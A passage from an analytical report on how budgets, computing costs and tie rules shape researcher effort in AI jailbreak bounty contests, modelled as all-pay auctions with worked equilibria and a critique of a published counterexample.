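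That price is irrelevant to someone who would never sell to criminals. There is little evidence about it for everyone else. Wang and colleagues say that exploit brokers, who buy flaws and resell them, tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes but want only a narrow range of flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite research that found underground prices comparable to or higher than bounties. Both comparisons concern conventional software flaws, and a jailbreak that stops working after one update may be worth much less.

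### How researchers respond to larger bounties

We can also learn about budgets and valuations from what happens when bounties rise. Using more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes from 2014 to 2020, Sridhar and Ng estimated that a 10% larger bounty brings in only 1% to 2% more valid reports, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. They concluded that researchers are largely motivated by things other than money.

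They also think the true response is probably larger, because they could not control for the severity of the bugs. Their statistical method corrects for some feedback between reports and other features of a programme, but not for the possibility that organisers set bounties according to how hard bugs are to find. The median bounty in the data was about $367, so the estimate is an unreliable guide to the effect of raising a prize from $25,000 to $50,000.

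Google's increase is a closer match because it was large and aimed at the hardest targets. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before it with the six months after. The overall elasticity was 0.206, close to the HackerOne estimate. It was 7.24 for the most sensitive systems, where reports rose from about one every three months to more than three a month. This second estimate is based on only about 6 flaws before the increase and 20 after, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4.

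Google also launched a separate Cloud bounty in October 2024, which may account for some of the growth. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in high-value bugs remained. A universal jailbreak is more like a high-value bug than a $367 website bug, so an organiser should not assume from the HackerOne estimate that a larger prize will have little effect.

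A weak response to money could also mean that researchers are already spending all they can. Doubling the prize does not let someone with 100 free hours work 120. The number of reports would then barely increase even if every researcher cared only about money, so we cannot tell from a low elasticity alone whether motives or budgets are responsible. If budgets are the limit, more time or free computing will help more than a larger prize.

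However, researchers can move hours from one target to another. In Google's programme, people who had taken part before the increase found more of the high-value bugs afterwards but did not drive the overall rise, which suggests that they redirected their effort. The number of newcomers did not rise much, though more of them were highly productive. Maillart and colleagues found that researchers switch to newly launched programmes, and that discoveries in a programme fall roughly in proportion to time to the power of −0.4, so the tenth week brings about 40% as many as the first. But Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect of new programmes on the number of reports that existing ones receive. An organiser should at least check which other programmes are running before counting all of a researcher's free time as the budget.

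### What happens when more researchers arrive

The pandemic suddenly increased the hours people had available. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compared activity on the bounty platform Bugcrowd from March to May in each year from 2017 to 2021.

| | March–May 2019 | March–May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 21,157 | 53,098 |
| Valid reports, including duplicates | 9,525 | 25,864 |
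| Share of valid reports that earned money | 36% | 16% |
| Average payment for a paid report | $989 | $746 |

Valid reports rose by 172%, but most of the extra ones were duplicates. The figures imply that paid reports rose by only about a fifth. The average reward per valid report, counting unpaid ones, fell by about two thirds to $122. The share of valid reports that earned money fell proportionally less in invitation-only programmes, from 57% to 37%, than in public ones, where it fell from at least 20% to 7%.

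Zrahia and colleagues think that people who had lost jobs or were on leave had more time to search. A year later, the people who had joined during the 2020 period sent in 89% fewer reports, which fits this explanation. But Zrahia and colleagues did not observe anyone's employment, so the explanation is an inference. If it is right, budgets depend heavily on what else researchers could be doing, and an estimate made in one year may be badly wrong the next.

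In an AI programme too, adding researchers can reduce each one's chance of being paid much faster than it adds new findings, though the effect may differ in size. Many newcomers on Bugcrowd presumably found the same easy bugs, whereas a well-guarded model may have few easy jailbreaks. The AI bounties that require an application are also more like Bugcrowd's private programmes than its public ones.

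### Entrants who run AI agents

An AI agent can search for flaws without taking up much of its owner's time. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports using agents to find vulnerabilities in Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, firmware and web applications, and found that one iterative workflow worked on all of them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents can make it worthwhile to attack software too little used to justify a human expert's time. Both papers concern software flaws, but automating the search for jailbreaks involves the same kind of costs.

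These entrants spend their budgets mainly on computing. The price of one successful run is a misleading guide to how many successes a budget can buy, because most of the money may go to failed runs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting AI-assisted discoveries also record failed runs, computing and software costs, the work of building the system around the model, and the hours people spend checking results.

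Suppose that, with all of this included, A's agents do for $50 what a skilled person does in an hour. If A has $20,000, it can buy the equivalent of 400 hours, which is a budget of 40 at the common rate of $100 an hour. Each unit of effort costs A only 0.5, so A acts as if winning were worth 40/0.5 = 80. B, who works alone for 100 hours, still has a budget of 10 and a valuation of 30. If the cost of running agents then halves, A's budget doubles to 80 even though A has no more money than before.

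Budgets can therefore become far more unequal than when people did all the searching. Nobody has more than 168 hours in a week, but one entrant may have a thousand times as much money for computing as another. Agents also change which limits matter. A short deadline hurts B, while A can run many agents at once and use the whole budget in a few days. A quota of 200 queries a week might not affect B but could leave A's agents idle most of the time. An organiser who gives everyone the same quota may unintentionally limit the richest entrant.

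The number of reports does not show how much effort researchers put in, because a poor report now takes almost no effort to produce. Oyama and colleagues cite Bugcrowd's statement that its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that Google froze its open-source bounty amid complaints from technology companies about badly researched AI-generated reports. An entrant who submits a thousand such reports may have put in less effort than one who submits a single working jailbreak.

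Wang and colleagues, whose data end in 2024, warn that AI tools are likely to change bug hunting dramatically. If many entrants run similar agents on the same few models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so duplicates could increase, as they did on Bugcrowd in 2020.

### Three comparisons to make

With budgets and valuations in the same unit, an organiser can ask three things about A and B.

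1. Is the smaller budget below both valuations? If it is at least 30, B's valuation, neither researcher needs more than they have and the equilibrium without budgets still applies.
2. Are the budgets equal? If A can spend even slightly more than B, A can beat B's highest possible effort for certain.
3. If they are equal, are they below half the lower valuation, which is 15 here? If both spend everything, B's half chance of winning is worth 15, so the tie is worth B's while only if the budget is below 15.

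The answers differ for quite ordinary pairs of entrants:

| Entrants | A's budget | B's budget | Smaller budget below 30? | Equal? | Both below 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours each | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 200 hours each | 20 | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A runs agents, B has 100 hours | 40 | 10 | Yes | No | No, only B's |
| Two teams with 400 hours each | 40 | 40 | No | Yes | No |

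Mistakes in these estimates can change the answers. Suppose the organiser thinks A and B each have 100 hours worth $100 an hour, but their time is really worth $200 an hour. Their budgets are then 20, not 10 (in thousands of dollars), and B loses 5 on average from a tie at full effort instead of gaining 5. Overestimating what the prize is worth to B has a similar effect. If B expects to receive only half of the advertised 30, B's valuation is 15, and B's budget of 10 is no longer less than half of that (7.5).

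Wrongly assuming that two researchers, A and B, have equal budgets can be worse. If both have 10 and spend it all, B gains 5 on average. If A actually has 11 and spends 10.1, B loses 10 every time. The same error would matter much less in a lottery contest.

An organiser who ignores budgets would expect A and B to spend 26.25 between them. If each has a budget of only 10, they cannot spend more than 20, however large the prize is. The organiser might mistake the shortfall for a lack of interest and double the prize, when a longer deadline would have increased their spending more.

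The comparisons are safer with a range. If a researcher has between 80 and 130 hours, worth between $60 and $120 each, the budget is between 4.8 and 15.6, which is clearly below 30 and probably below 15. But overlapping ranges can't show that two budgets are equal, and researchers usually know even less about each other's budgets than the organiser does. Budgets are most likely to be exactly equal when everyone runs into the same limit, such as a query quota that is too small for any of them.

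## Working out how two researchers with limited budgets behave

A and B still value winning at 40 and 30, and whoever makes more effort still wins for certain, but each now has a budget, which the other knows. If both budgets are at least 30, the earlier equilibrium still applies. If either is lower, the outcome depends heavily on whether the budgets are equal. When both have 10, each spends all of it. When one has more than 10 and the other still has 10, the one with 10 usually stays out.

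### Equal budgets below 15

Suppose each researcher has a budget of m, and m is less than 15, half of B's valuation. If both spend everything, they tie and a coin flip decides the winner. A's expected payoff is 20 − m and B's is 15 − m, both positive. Neither can spend more, and a researcher who spends less loses and gets at most zero, so neither gains by changing.

When each researcher has a budget of 14, both use all of it, so total effort is 28. Expected payoffs are 6 for A and 1 for B. Unlike the game without budget limits, this one has an equilibrium in which neither researcher randomizes, because neither can raise their effort to beat the other.

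Che and Gale show that there is no other equilibrium. A researcher who spends the full 14 at worst ties, which guarantees an average gain of at least 6 for A and 1 for B. In a mixed equilibrium, at least one of them would gain nothing on average and would do better by always spending 14.

Total effort is 2m, so for budgets between about 13.1 and 15 it exceeds the 26.25 that A and B spend without budget limits. A low budget hurts A more than B. When A can spend up to 30, B stays out a quarter of the time. With budgets of 14, A can no longer outspend B, so B always competes. B's average effort rises from 11.25 to 14, while A's falls only from 15 to 14. A's chance of winning drops from 62.5% to 50%.

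With a budget of exactly 15, B only breaks even in a tie, so B is indifferent between spending everything and staying out. Che and Gale find a range of equilibria in which A always spends 15, while B spends 15 at least three quarters of the time and otherwise nothing. Average total effort ranges from 26.25 to 30 across these equilibria.

### Equal budgets between 15 and 30

If both budgets are 20 and both researchers spend everything, B loses 5 on average. B would rather stay out, but then A would spend almost nothing and B would want to come back. So the researchers randomise again, but differently than they did without budget limits.

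Che and Gale's solution uses the higher valuation v1, the lower valuation v2, the common budget m and a cutoff b′ = 2m − v2:

- A spends m with probability 2(v2 − m)/v2, and otherwise picks an effort uniformly between 0 and b′.
- B spends nothing with probability 1 − v2/v1 and m with probability 2(v2 − m)/v1, and otherwise picks uniformly between 0 and b′.

With budgets of 20, the cutoff is 10 and the probabilities are as follows.

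| Effort | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Above 0 and up to 10, evenly spread | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Between 10 and 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 20 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

To check that this is an equilibrium, we need each researcher's payoff from every effort they use:

- A, spending x up to 10, beats B with probability 1/4 + x/40, and expects 40 × (1/4 + x/40) − x = 10.
- A, spending 20, wins outright half the time and wins half of the remaining ties. That is a 75% chance, so A expects 30 − 20 = 10.
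- B, spending x up to 10, beats A with probability x/30, and expects 30 × x/30 − x = 0.
- B, spending 20, wins outright a third of the time and wins half of the remaining ties. That is a chance of two thirds, so B expects 20 − 20 = 0.

An effort between 10 and 20 does worse. At 15, A would win half the time and gain 5 on average, while B would win a third of the time and lose 5 on average. Liu and colleagues give this case, with every amount divided by ten, as an example with no equilibrium, but the strategies above form one.

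Nobody spends between 10 and 20. An effort of 19 beats the same rivals as an effort of 10 and still loses to anyone who spends 20, so a researcher considering 19 should either save 9 or spend one more for an even chance in a tie. Going from 10 to 20 raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 75% and B's from one third to two thirds. For each of them, the increase is worth exactly the 10 it costs.

The same comparison gives the cutoff b′. A spends b′ or less with probability b′/30. If B spends the full budget m, B wins all of those contests and half of the others, so B's chance of winning is (1 + b′/30)/2. B's payoff must be zero, so 30 times that chance equals m, which gives b′ = 2m − 30.

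Without budget limits, A could secure almost 10 by spending slightly over 30. A can't do that with a budget of 20, but still expects 10 because B sometimes stays out. Raising effort by a given amount costs both researchers the same, but winning is worth a third more to A. For both to be indifferent between the efforts they choose, B must choose each range of positive efforts three quarters as often as A does, as the table shows (1/4 against 1/3, and 1/2 against 2/3). Since A always spends something, B spends something three quarters of the time and stays out the rest. A tiny effort therefore wins A the prize a quarter of the time, which is worth 10.

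On average A spends 15 and B spends 11.25, and A wins 62.5% of the time, all the same as without budget limits. Only the pattern of spending changes, with both researchers spending their full budget of 20 in one contest out of three.

The averages are the same for any equal budgets between 15 and 30. With budgets of 25, the gap runs from 20 to 25, and A spends the full budget only a third of the time. With budgets of 16, A spends the full budget 93% of the time and B 70%, and B stays out for most of the remaining 30%. If both budgets then fall from 16 to 14, B stops staying out and average total effort rises from 26.25 to 28, which is one reason an organiser might consider limiting effort.

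A budget of 20 is also exactly half of A's valuation. Che and Gale mention an additional equilibrium for this case, but B would deviate from it. In it, B always spends 20 and A spends either 20 or nothing. If A spends nothing with probability q, B expects 15q − 5 from spending 20 but almost 30q from a very small effort, which is always more. *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech, 2015) extends Che and Gale's model to other tie rules and finds only one equilibrium at this budget.

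### What people did in an experiment

*Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) reports a laboratory test of these predictions in Bonn with 240 participants, mostly undergraduates. In each round, a strong player who valued the prize at 180 units of play money met a weak player who valued it at 60. Both had the same spending limit, which differed between groups. A limit of 200 should have no effect. A limit of 53 is between half and all of the weak player's valuation, like the budgets of 20 above. A limit of 29 is just under half, like the budgets of 14.

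The table shows average spending after participants had had some practice, for the groups in which a coin flip settled ties.

| Limit | Strong player, predicted and actual | Weak player, predicted and actual | Total, predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 and 33.3 | 10 and 12.4 | 40 and 45.7 |
| 53 | 30 and 35.2 | 10 and 17.5 | 40 and 52.8 |
| 29 | 29 and 25.2 | 29 and 20.2 | 58 and 45.4 |

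The strictest limit encouraged the weak players, who spent over 60% more than they did under the limit of 200. But strong players cut back more than the theory predicts, and total spending did not rise. None of the differences in total spending between these three groups was statistically significant.

Across all rounds with a spending limit of 29, strong players spent the full amount 84% of the time and weak players 68% of the time. Weak players spent nothing 22% of the time, although in theory they should never do so. This was a mistake given how their opponents actually played, since spending 29 earned a weak player 6.2 on average and no other amount earned more than 3.0.

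In equilibrium, though, a weak player could expect to gain only 1 from spending 29. Similarly, with budgets of 14, B risks 14 for an average gain of 1, and a real researcher might well decide to stay out. If B stayed out 22% of the time, A would still do best to spend 14, but total effort would fall from 28 to an average of 24.9, which is less than the model predicts without budget limits. So even if most people behave roughly as the model predicts, equal budgets just under 15 may not increase total effort.

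The experiment differs from a jailbreak contest in ways that could matter. The ratio of valuations was three to one, much wider than 40 to 30, and participants chose a number on a screen instead of searching. The two participants in each pair also had the same spending limit, so the results do not test what happens when one researcher can spend more than the other.

### When one researcher can spend more

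Suppose A has 20 and B has only 10. A can win for certain by spending slightly more than 10, which leaves A with almost 30. But A will not do this every time, because B would then never compete and A could win by spending much less.

The equilibrium follows from the same reasoning as without budget limits. A must also earn 30 on average from very small efforts, which win only when B stays out. So 40 times the probability that B stays out must equal 30, which means B stays out three quarters of the time. B earns nothing by staying out, so B's other efforts must also earn nothing on average. For any x below 10, A must therefore spend less than x with probability x/30. This means A spends less than 10 a third of the time, with all amounts between 0 and 10 equally likely. A spends exactly 10 the other two thirds of the time, because A has no reason to spend more.

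Liu and colleagues give this solution as one case of a general theorem. They assume that if both researchers spend 10, the richer one wins, which reflects A's ability to spend a cent more than B. The equilibrium depends on this assumption, because if a coin flip decided ties, B could spend 10, win two thirds of the time and gain 10 on average.

Under their tie rule, the payoffs are:

- A, spending x up to 10, expects 40 × (3/4 + x/40) − x = 30.
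- B, spending x below 10, expects 30 × x/30 − x = 0.
- B, spending exactly 10, wins only when A spends less, and expects 30 × 1/3 − 10 = 0.

A spends 8.3 on average and B only 1.25, so total effort averages 9.6. A wins about 96% of the time, but B's occasional attempts keep A from winning with almost no effort.

Szech explains how this differs from the equilibrium without budget limits. Each researcher chooses efforts between 0 and 10 just as often as before. Whenever A would have spent more than 10, A now spends exactly 10. B would have spent more than 10 half the time, and now stays out instead. Since B already stayed out a quarter of the time, B now stays out three quarters of the time.

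If we swap the budgets, so that A has 10 and B has 20, B spends 10 three quarters of the time and otherwise picks an effort between 0 and 10. A stays out two thirds of the time and otherwise picks from the same range. B's expected payoff is now 20 and A's is zero, even though A values winning more. B wins 96% of the time, and total effort averages 10.4.

A larger budget therefore beats a higher valuation. Pastine and Pastine (2022), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, reach the same conclusion for a much broader class of contests. They define a contestant's reach as the most they are able and willing to spend, which here is the smaller of their budget and their valuation. When two contestants have different reaches, the one with the longer reach has an expected payoff equal to their own valuation minus the other's reach, and the other has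 an expected payoff of zero. Both payoffs can be calculated this way without knowing either contestant's strategy.

This rule also shows what a bigger budget is worth. If A already has 20 and B has 10, another 20 for A changes nothing, because A never spends more than 10. If B's budget rises from 10 to 12, A's payoff falls from 30 to 28, but B still expects zero and gains only by overtaking A. Pastine and Pastine point out that if contestants can pay to increase their budgets beforehand, those investments become an all-pay contest of their own, in which each contestant wants to get just ahead of the other or not invest at all. If both start with budgets of 10, a tiny advantage in computing would raise A's payoff from 10 to almost 30, or B's from 5 to almost 20 if B got the advantage first.

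An organiser can't tell how large A's budget is from what A spends. Suppose A runs the AI agents described earlier, with a budget of 40 and an effective valuation of 80. Against B's budget of 10, A still spends at most 10. B now stays out seven times in eight, and total effort falls to 9.0. With the agents, A could search far more thoroughly than B, but competition with B gives A no reason to do so.

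### How inequality changes total effort

Liu and colleagues' strategies imply a simple formula for total effort when budgets are unequal and the smaller one, L, is below 30. Call the richer researcher's valuation vr and the poorer one's vp. Average total effort is then

L − (L²/2) × (1/vp − 1/vr).

The term after the minus sign is small when L is small, and it is zero if both researchers value winning equally. So when the smaller budget is low, the two researchers together spend about as much as that budget. If their budgets are equal and below 15, together they spend twice the budget each one has.

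The most important result for an organiser is that raising one researcher's budget can reduce total effort. If A and B each have 10, total effort is 20. If A's budget then rises to 20 and B's stays at 10, total effort drops to 9.6. B's average effort falls from 10 to 1.25, while A spends a little less and wins far more often. Free computing that only one of them can use would have this effect. If B's budget rose to 20 as well, total effort would be 26.25.

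| A's budget | B's budget | What A spends | What B spends | Payoffs of A and B | A's chance of winning | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 30 or more | 0–30, evenly spread | 0 (1/4) or 0–30 (3/4) | 10 and 0 | 62.5% | 26.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0–10 (1/3) or 20 (2/3) | 0 (1/4), 0–10 (1/4) or 20 (1/2) | 10 and 0 | 62.5% | 26.25 |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 6 and 1 | 50% | 28 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 and 5 | 50% | 20 |
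| 20 | 10 | 0–10 (1/3) or 10 (2/3) | 0 (3/4) or 0–10 (1/4) | 30 and 0 | 96% | 9.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 (2/3) or 0–10 (1/3) | 0–10 (1/4) or 10 (3/4) | 0 and 20 | 4% | 10.4 |
| 29 | 40 | 0 (1/30) or 0–29 (29/30) | 0–29 (29/40) or 29 (11/40) | 0 and 1 | 35% | 32.5 |

The last row is an exception to the rule that unequal budgets reduce effort. Hart (2016), in *Allocation Games with Caps*, solves all-pay auctions in which the two bidders face different limits, and finds that such limits can increase total effort significantly. In our example, this happens when A's budget is between about 24 and 30 and B's is larger. B's larger budget then offsets A's higher valuation, which makes the contest closer. B would stay out a quarter of the time without budget limits, but in the last row spends 29 about that often. If A had the larger budget, it would add to A's existing advantage. With budgets of 30 for A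 and 29 for B, total effort would be 25.5.

Unequal valuations have effects of their own, and these also depend on budgets. Suppose B's valuation stays at 30 while A's reputation gain varies.

| Budgets of A and B | Total effort if A's valuation is 30 | If it is 40 | If it is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 each, or 30 or more each | 30 | 26.25 | 22.5 |
| 10 each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 and 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
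| 10 and 20 | 10 | 10.4 | 10.8 |

Without tight budgets, a bigger reputation gain for A reduces total effort, as before. With equal budgets of 10, it has no effect, because both researchers already spend their full budgets. When budgets are small and unequal, the effect is slight, and its direction depends on who is richer. If A is poorer, a bigger gain makes B spend the full 10 more often to keep A out, so total effort rises.

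The drop from 20 to 9.6 matters to an organiser only to the extent that the all-pay auction fits the programme. In the lottery contest, neither researcher wants to spend as much as 10, so raising A's budget from 10 to 20 would leave total effort at 17.1. The drop is a danger mainly on leaderboards that count many separate successes.

Even there, equal budgets may be rare. In the model, a budget of 10.1 is enough for A to push B out, just as a budget of 20 is, provided both researchers know about it. A shared query quota would not guarantee equality either, because, as Pastine and Pastine note, a tiny difference in how effectively contestants turn spending into results makes their limits unequal. If A gets 1% more out of each query, A's best possible result beats B's, and the model predicts a total effort of about 10 instead of 20. Real researchers are unlikely to react so sharply to a 1%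 difference that they can barely measure. But a large advantage that everyone can see, such as one team's access to far more computing, could well deter the others from entering.

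## Checking whether an equilibrium exists

The strategies in the last section are a sound basis for a forecast only if they form an equilibrium, and the published results seem to conflict on when one exists. Liu and colleagues conclude that one contest with equal budgets has no equilibrium, but Che and Gale had already solved that contest. Liu and colleagues also give a solution for unequal budgets, but Pastine and Pastine describe a contest of the same kind in which such a solution fails.

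One of these claims is wrong. The others are consistent once we specify who wins a tie and whether each contestant must choose a single effort level or may randomize. The answers below are for A and B, who value winning at 40 and 30.

| Budgets of A and B | Who wins a tie | Is there an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, 15 or less | Coin toss | Yes, both spend their whole budget |
| Equal, more than 15 | Coin toss | Yes, but only in mixed strategies |
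| Unequal, both at least 30 | Coin toss | Yes, but only in mixed strategies |
| Unequal, the smaller below 30 | The richer researcher | Yes, but only in mixed strategies |
| Unequal, the smaller below 30 | Coin toss | No |

### When definite efforts are stable

Liu and colleagues show that A and B have an equilibrium in definite efforts only if their budgets are equal and no more than half the lower valuation, which is 15 here. They assume a coin toss settles a tie between researchers with equal budgets.

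Unequal efforts can't be an equilibrium, for the same reason as in the contest without budgets. A loser who has spent anything would do better to spend nothing, and a winner whose rival spends nothing would do better to spend less. A budget never prevents either change, because both save money, so only ties remain to be checked.

A tie can last only if neither researcher can break it. If both spend 8 and A has a budget of 10, A can spend 8.1 and turn an even chance into a certain win, which raises A's payoff from 12 to 31.9. Each researcher must therefore already be spending everything they have, and since they have tied, their budgets must be equal. (At a tied effort of 30 or more, B would lose money and drop out.)

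B must also prefer the tie to staying out. An even chance of winning is worth 15 to B, so B will spend its whole budget if that budget is 15 or less, but not if it is 16. The same chance is worth 20 to A, so B's lower valuation sets the limit on the budget.

Total effort changes little when both budgets slightly exceed the limit of 15, but it can fall sharply when one budget is slightly larger than the other. If A has 14.1 and B has 14, and the richer researcher wins ties, B stays out 65% of the time and total effort averages 13.2, compared with 28 when both have 14.

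Liu and colleagues' lemma omits one trivial exception. If B has no budget and ties go to A as the richer researcher, both spending nothing is an equilibrium, because B has no other option and A cannot do better than win for free.

### The supposed counterexample

Liu and colleagues mistakenly conclude that no equilibrium exists, even in mixed strategies, when two players have budgets of 2 and value the prize at 4 and 3. Multiplying every amount by ten gives the contest between A and B with budgets of 20. This changes only the unit of money, so the incentives are the same, and both versions settle ties by a coin toss.

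In Che and Gale's solution from the last section, A spends 20 with probability 2/3 and otherwise picks an effort uniformly between 0 and 10. B spends 20 with probability 1/2, stays out with probability 1/4, and otherwise picks an effort uniformly between 0 and 10.

To check that this is an equilibrium, we hold one researcher's strategy fixed and calculate what the other would earn from every effort level within their budget, including levels they never choose.

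| Effort | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff | B's chance of winning | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| x, above 0 and up to 10 | 1/4 + x/40 | 10 | x/30 | 0 |
| x, between 10 and 20 | 1/2 | 20 − x, so less than 10 | 1/3 | 10 − x, so less than 0 |
| 20 | 3/4 | 10 | 2/3 | 0 |

The last section worked out the payoffs from efforts above zero, so only the first row, for zero effort, is left to check. If A spends nothing, A can win only by a coin toss when B also spends nothing, which happens a quarter of the time. A therefore has a one-in-eight chance of winning, which is worth 5. If B spends nothing, B never wins, because A always spends something.

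A therefore can't earn more than 10, and B can't earn more than zero. Each uses only efforts that earn these amounts. Randomising differently would not help, since a mixed strategy earns an average of what its separate efforts earn. No one gains by changing only their own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium and the claim that none exists is false.

An organiser can test any forecast of this kind in the same way, without knowing its derivation. The forecast is wrong if even one effort earns more than it allows.

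### Where the proof goes wrong

Liu and colleagues consider three possible forms of equilibrium. In the first, both researchers always spend 20, but then B would lose 5 on average and drop out. In the second, one always spends 20 while the other switches between 20 and nothing, and Liu and colleagues correctly rule that out too. In the third, both researchers spread their efforts over the whole range from 0 to 20.

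For this form, they point out that if A spends exactly 20 with positive probability, B will avoid efforts just below 20, because B could go up slightly to 20 and win half of the contests in which A spends 20. This is correct, and it implies a gap below 20. But they had argued in an earlier lemma that the efforts cover the whole range, so they treat the gap as a contradiction and conclude that neither researcher can have a mass point at 20.

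Without that lemma, the same reasoning leads towards the true equilibrium. If neither researcher had a mass point at 20, an effort of 20 would win for certain, giving A a payoff of 20 and B a payoff of 10. Both would expect to gain, but in a mixed equilibrium at least one researcher gains nothing on average. So at least one of them must have a mass point at 20, and the gap follows. Che and Gale use this argument to show that both researchers have a mass point there.

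The faulty lemma relies on a theorem by Baye and colleagues about contests without budget limits. To apply it, Liu and colleagues construct a new contest that has no budget limits and in which A values winning at only 20, the old budget. They keep A's strategy and change B's by removing the cases in which B spends 20. B now stays out half the time and otherwise picks an effort uniformly at random between 0 and 10.

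These strategies are not an equilibrium of the new contest, so the theorem does not apply. A would now expect a payoff of 10 from any positive effort up to 10, but 0 from spending 20, because a certain win worth 20 would cost 20. A would therefore never choose to spend 20, but the strategy has A spending 20 two thirds of the time. Swapping the roles of A and B in the construction does not help, because B would then always want to spend exactly 10.

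A theorem about unlimited budgets doesn't cover what happens when researchers share a budget limit. Without budgets, a researcher whose rival often spends exactly 20 can win those contests by spending 20.1, so nobody can keep a mass point at 20. When both have a budget of 20, neither can spend more than 20, so this argument no longer rules out a mass point there.

The same mistaken reasoning would rule out an equilibrium at every equal budget between 15 and 30, and Liu and colleagues' main theorem gives no solution for equal budgets above half the lower valuation. Their results for unequal budgets still hold. When the richer researcher wins ties, B gains nothing by matching A's 10, so B has no reason to avoid efforts just below 10 and there is no gap. Szech's formulas give A and B these same strategies if both face a limit of 10 and A wins every tie.

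A contest between two researchers for one prize therefore always has an equilibrium under the tie rule that Liu and colleagues chose. The July 2025 version of their paper states the opposite in its abstract and conclusion, and no corrected version seems to have appeared.

### Whether there is another equilibrium

An organiser also needs to know whether this is the only equilibrium, because contestants could behave differently in another one. Che and Gale prove that the equilibrium is unique for every shared limit below 30 except 15 and 20, which are half of the two valuations. Liu and colleagues' example uses one of these two limits.

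The last section showed that the second equilibrium Che and Gale describe at 20 does not hold for A and B. In that equilibrium, B always spends 20 and A spends either 20 or nothing. It fails whenever the two valuations differ, because B is willing to spend the full budget every time only if the budget is at most half of B's valuation, and here it is half of A's, which is higher. Liu and colleagues reject these strategies on related grounds, since A would have to stay out with a probability of at most −1/3.

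Szech proves that the equilibrium in the table is the only one. Szech first shows that, in any equilibrium, each researcher may have a mass point at zero or at the limit and otherwise spreads their effort evenly from zero up to a common cutoff. At most one researcher can have a mass point at zero.

If the limit is 20, both researchers must also spend exactly 20 some of the time. Each must then get the same expected payoff from a tiny effort, from the cutoff and from the limit. These conditions leave two candidates, one in which B sometimes stays out and one in which A does. Only the first can be an equilibrium, because the second would give B an expected payoff of −10 and B can always get zero by staying out.

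With equal budgets of 20, an organiser can therefore rely on the last section's forecast.

### How a coin toss can remove every equilibrium

Now suppose A has 20 and B has 10. In the last section's solution, A spends exactly 10 with probability 2/3 and wins the tie if B also spends 10. If a coin toss settles the tie instead, B can spend 10 and gain 10 on average, so the solution is no longer an equilibrium.

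A could respond by raising its spending from 10 to 10.01, which B cannot match. But 10.001 would also win and cost less, and 10.0001 would cost even less. A wants to spend the smallest amount above 10, but none exists. Pastine and Pastine illustrate the problem with two contestants who both value a prize at 2, one of whom can spend at most 1. By matching the richer contestant's most common effort, the poorer one would win three quarters of the time and gain 0.5.

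So far we have shown only that one solution fails. To show that A and B have no equilibrium, suppose they had one.

1. A can win for certain with any effort above 10, so A must expect at least 30. Winning is worth 40, so every effort A uses must win at least 75% of the time.
2. A never spends more than 10, because a slightly smaller effort that is still above 10 would win just as surely.
3. B can therefore win at least half the time by spending 10, for an average gain of at least 5. Every effort B uses must earn at least that much.
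4. Both researchers' efforts must start from the same lowest level, because anyone who went lower than the other would be certain to lose there. Call this level z.
5. If A sometimes spends exactly z, A can at best tie there and wins no more than half the time, which is less than the required 75%.
6. If A never spends exactly z, A must use efforts barely above it. These can win 75% of the time only if B spends exactly z at least that often. But B would then lose every time at z, and could not earn 5.

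Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so there is no equilibrium. The same problem arises whenever the budgets differ and the smaller one is below both valuations. It doesn't arise when the budgets are equal, because neither researcher can go above the shared limit.

The problem also arises when only the winner pays. Levine, Mattozzi and Modica (2024), in *The tripartite auction folk theorem*, describe it in an ordinary sealed-bid auction. If one bidder bids 30 and will go no higher, a rival who is willing to pay 40 should bid just over 30. But if a coin toss breaks ties, the rival has no best bid either, because any bid above 30 could be slightly lower and still win.

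### Three ways to restore an equilibrium

The simplest fix is to let the richer researcher win a tie at the smaller budget. A is then sure to win with an effort of exactly 10, rather than "just over 10", and the last section's solution works again. Levine and colleagues adopt a similar rule, reasoning that the stronger bidder could have bid slightly more and the weaker one would not have followed. They also cite a theory by Simon and Zame, in which equilibria with such chosen tie rules are limits of equilibria in games with finitely many possible bids and ordinary tie rules.

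The second repair, suggested by those finite games, is to count effort in whole units. A contest with a finite number of possible efforts always has an equilibrium, even if a coin toss breaks ties. *All-Pay Auctions with Asymmetric Effort Constraints* (Cohen, Levi and Sela, 2017) gives an example with two players who value the prize at 8 and have budgets of 5 and 4. The richer player chooses 1, 3 or 5 and the poorer one chooses 0, 2 or 4, so they never tie.

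The same pattern works for A and B if they can spend only whole thousands of dollars:

| Effort | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 | 1/15 each | 0 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 | 0 | 1/20 each |
| 11 | 2/3 | Beyond B's budget |

There is now a smallest amount above 10, which is 11, and A spends it two thirds of the time. Spending 11 always wins and leaves A with 29. Spending 5 wins 85% of the time, which is worth 34 and also leaves A with 29. If B spends 6, B beats A's efforts of 1, 3 and 5. That gives B a 20% chance of winning, which is worth 6, so B breaks even.

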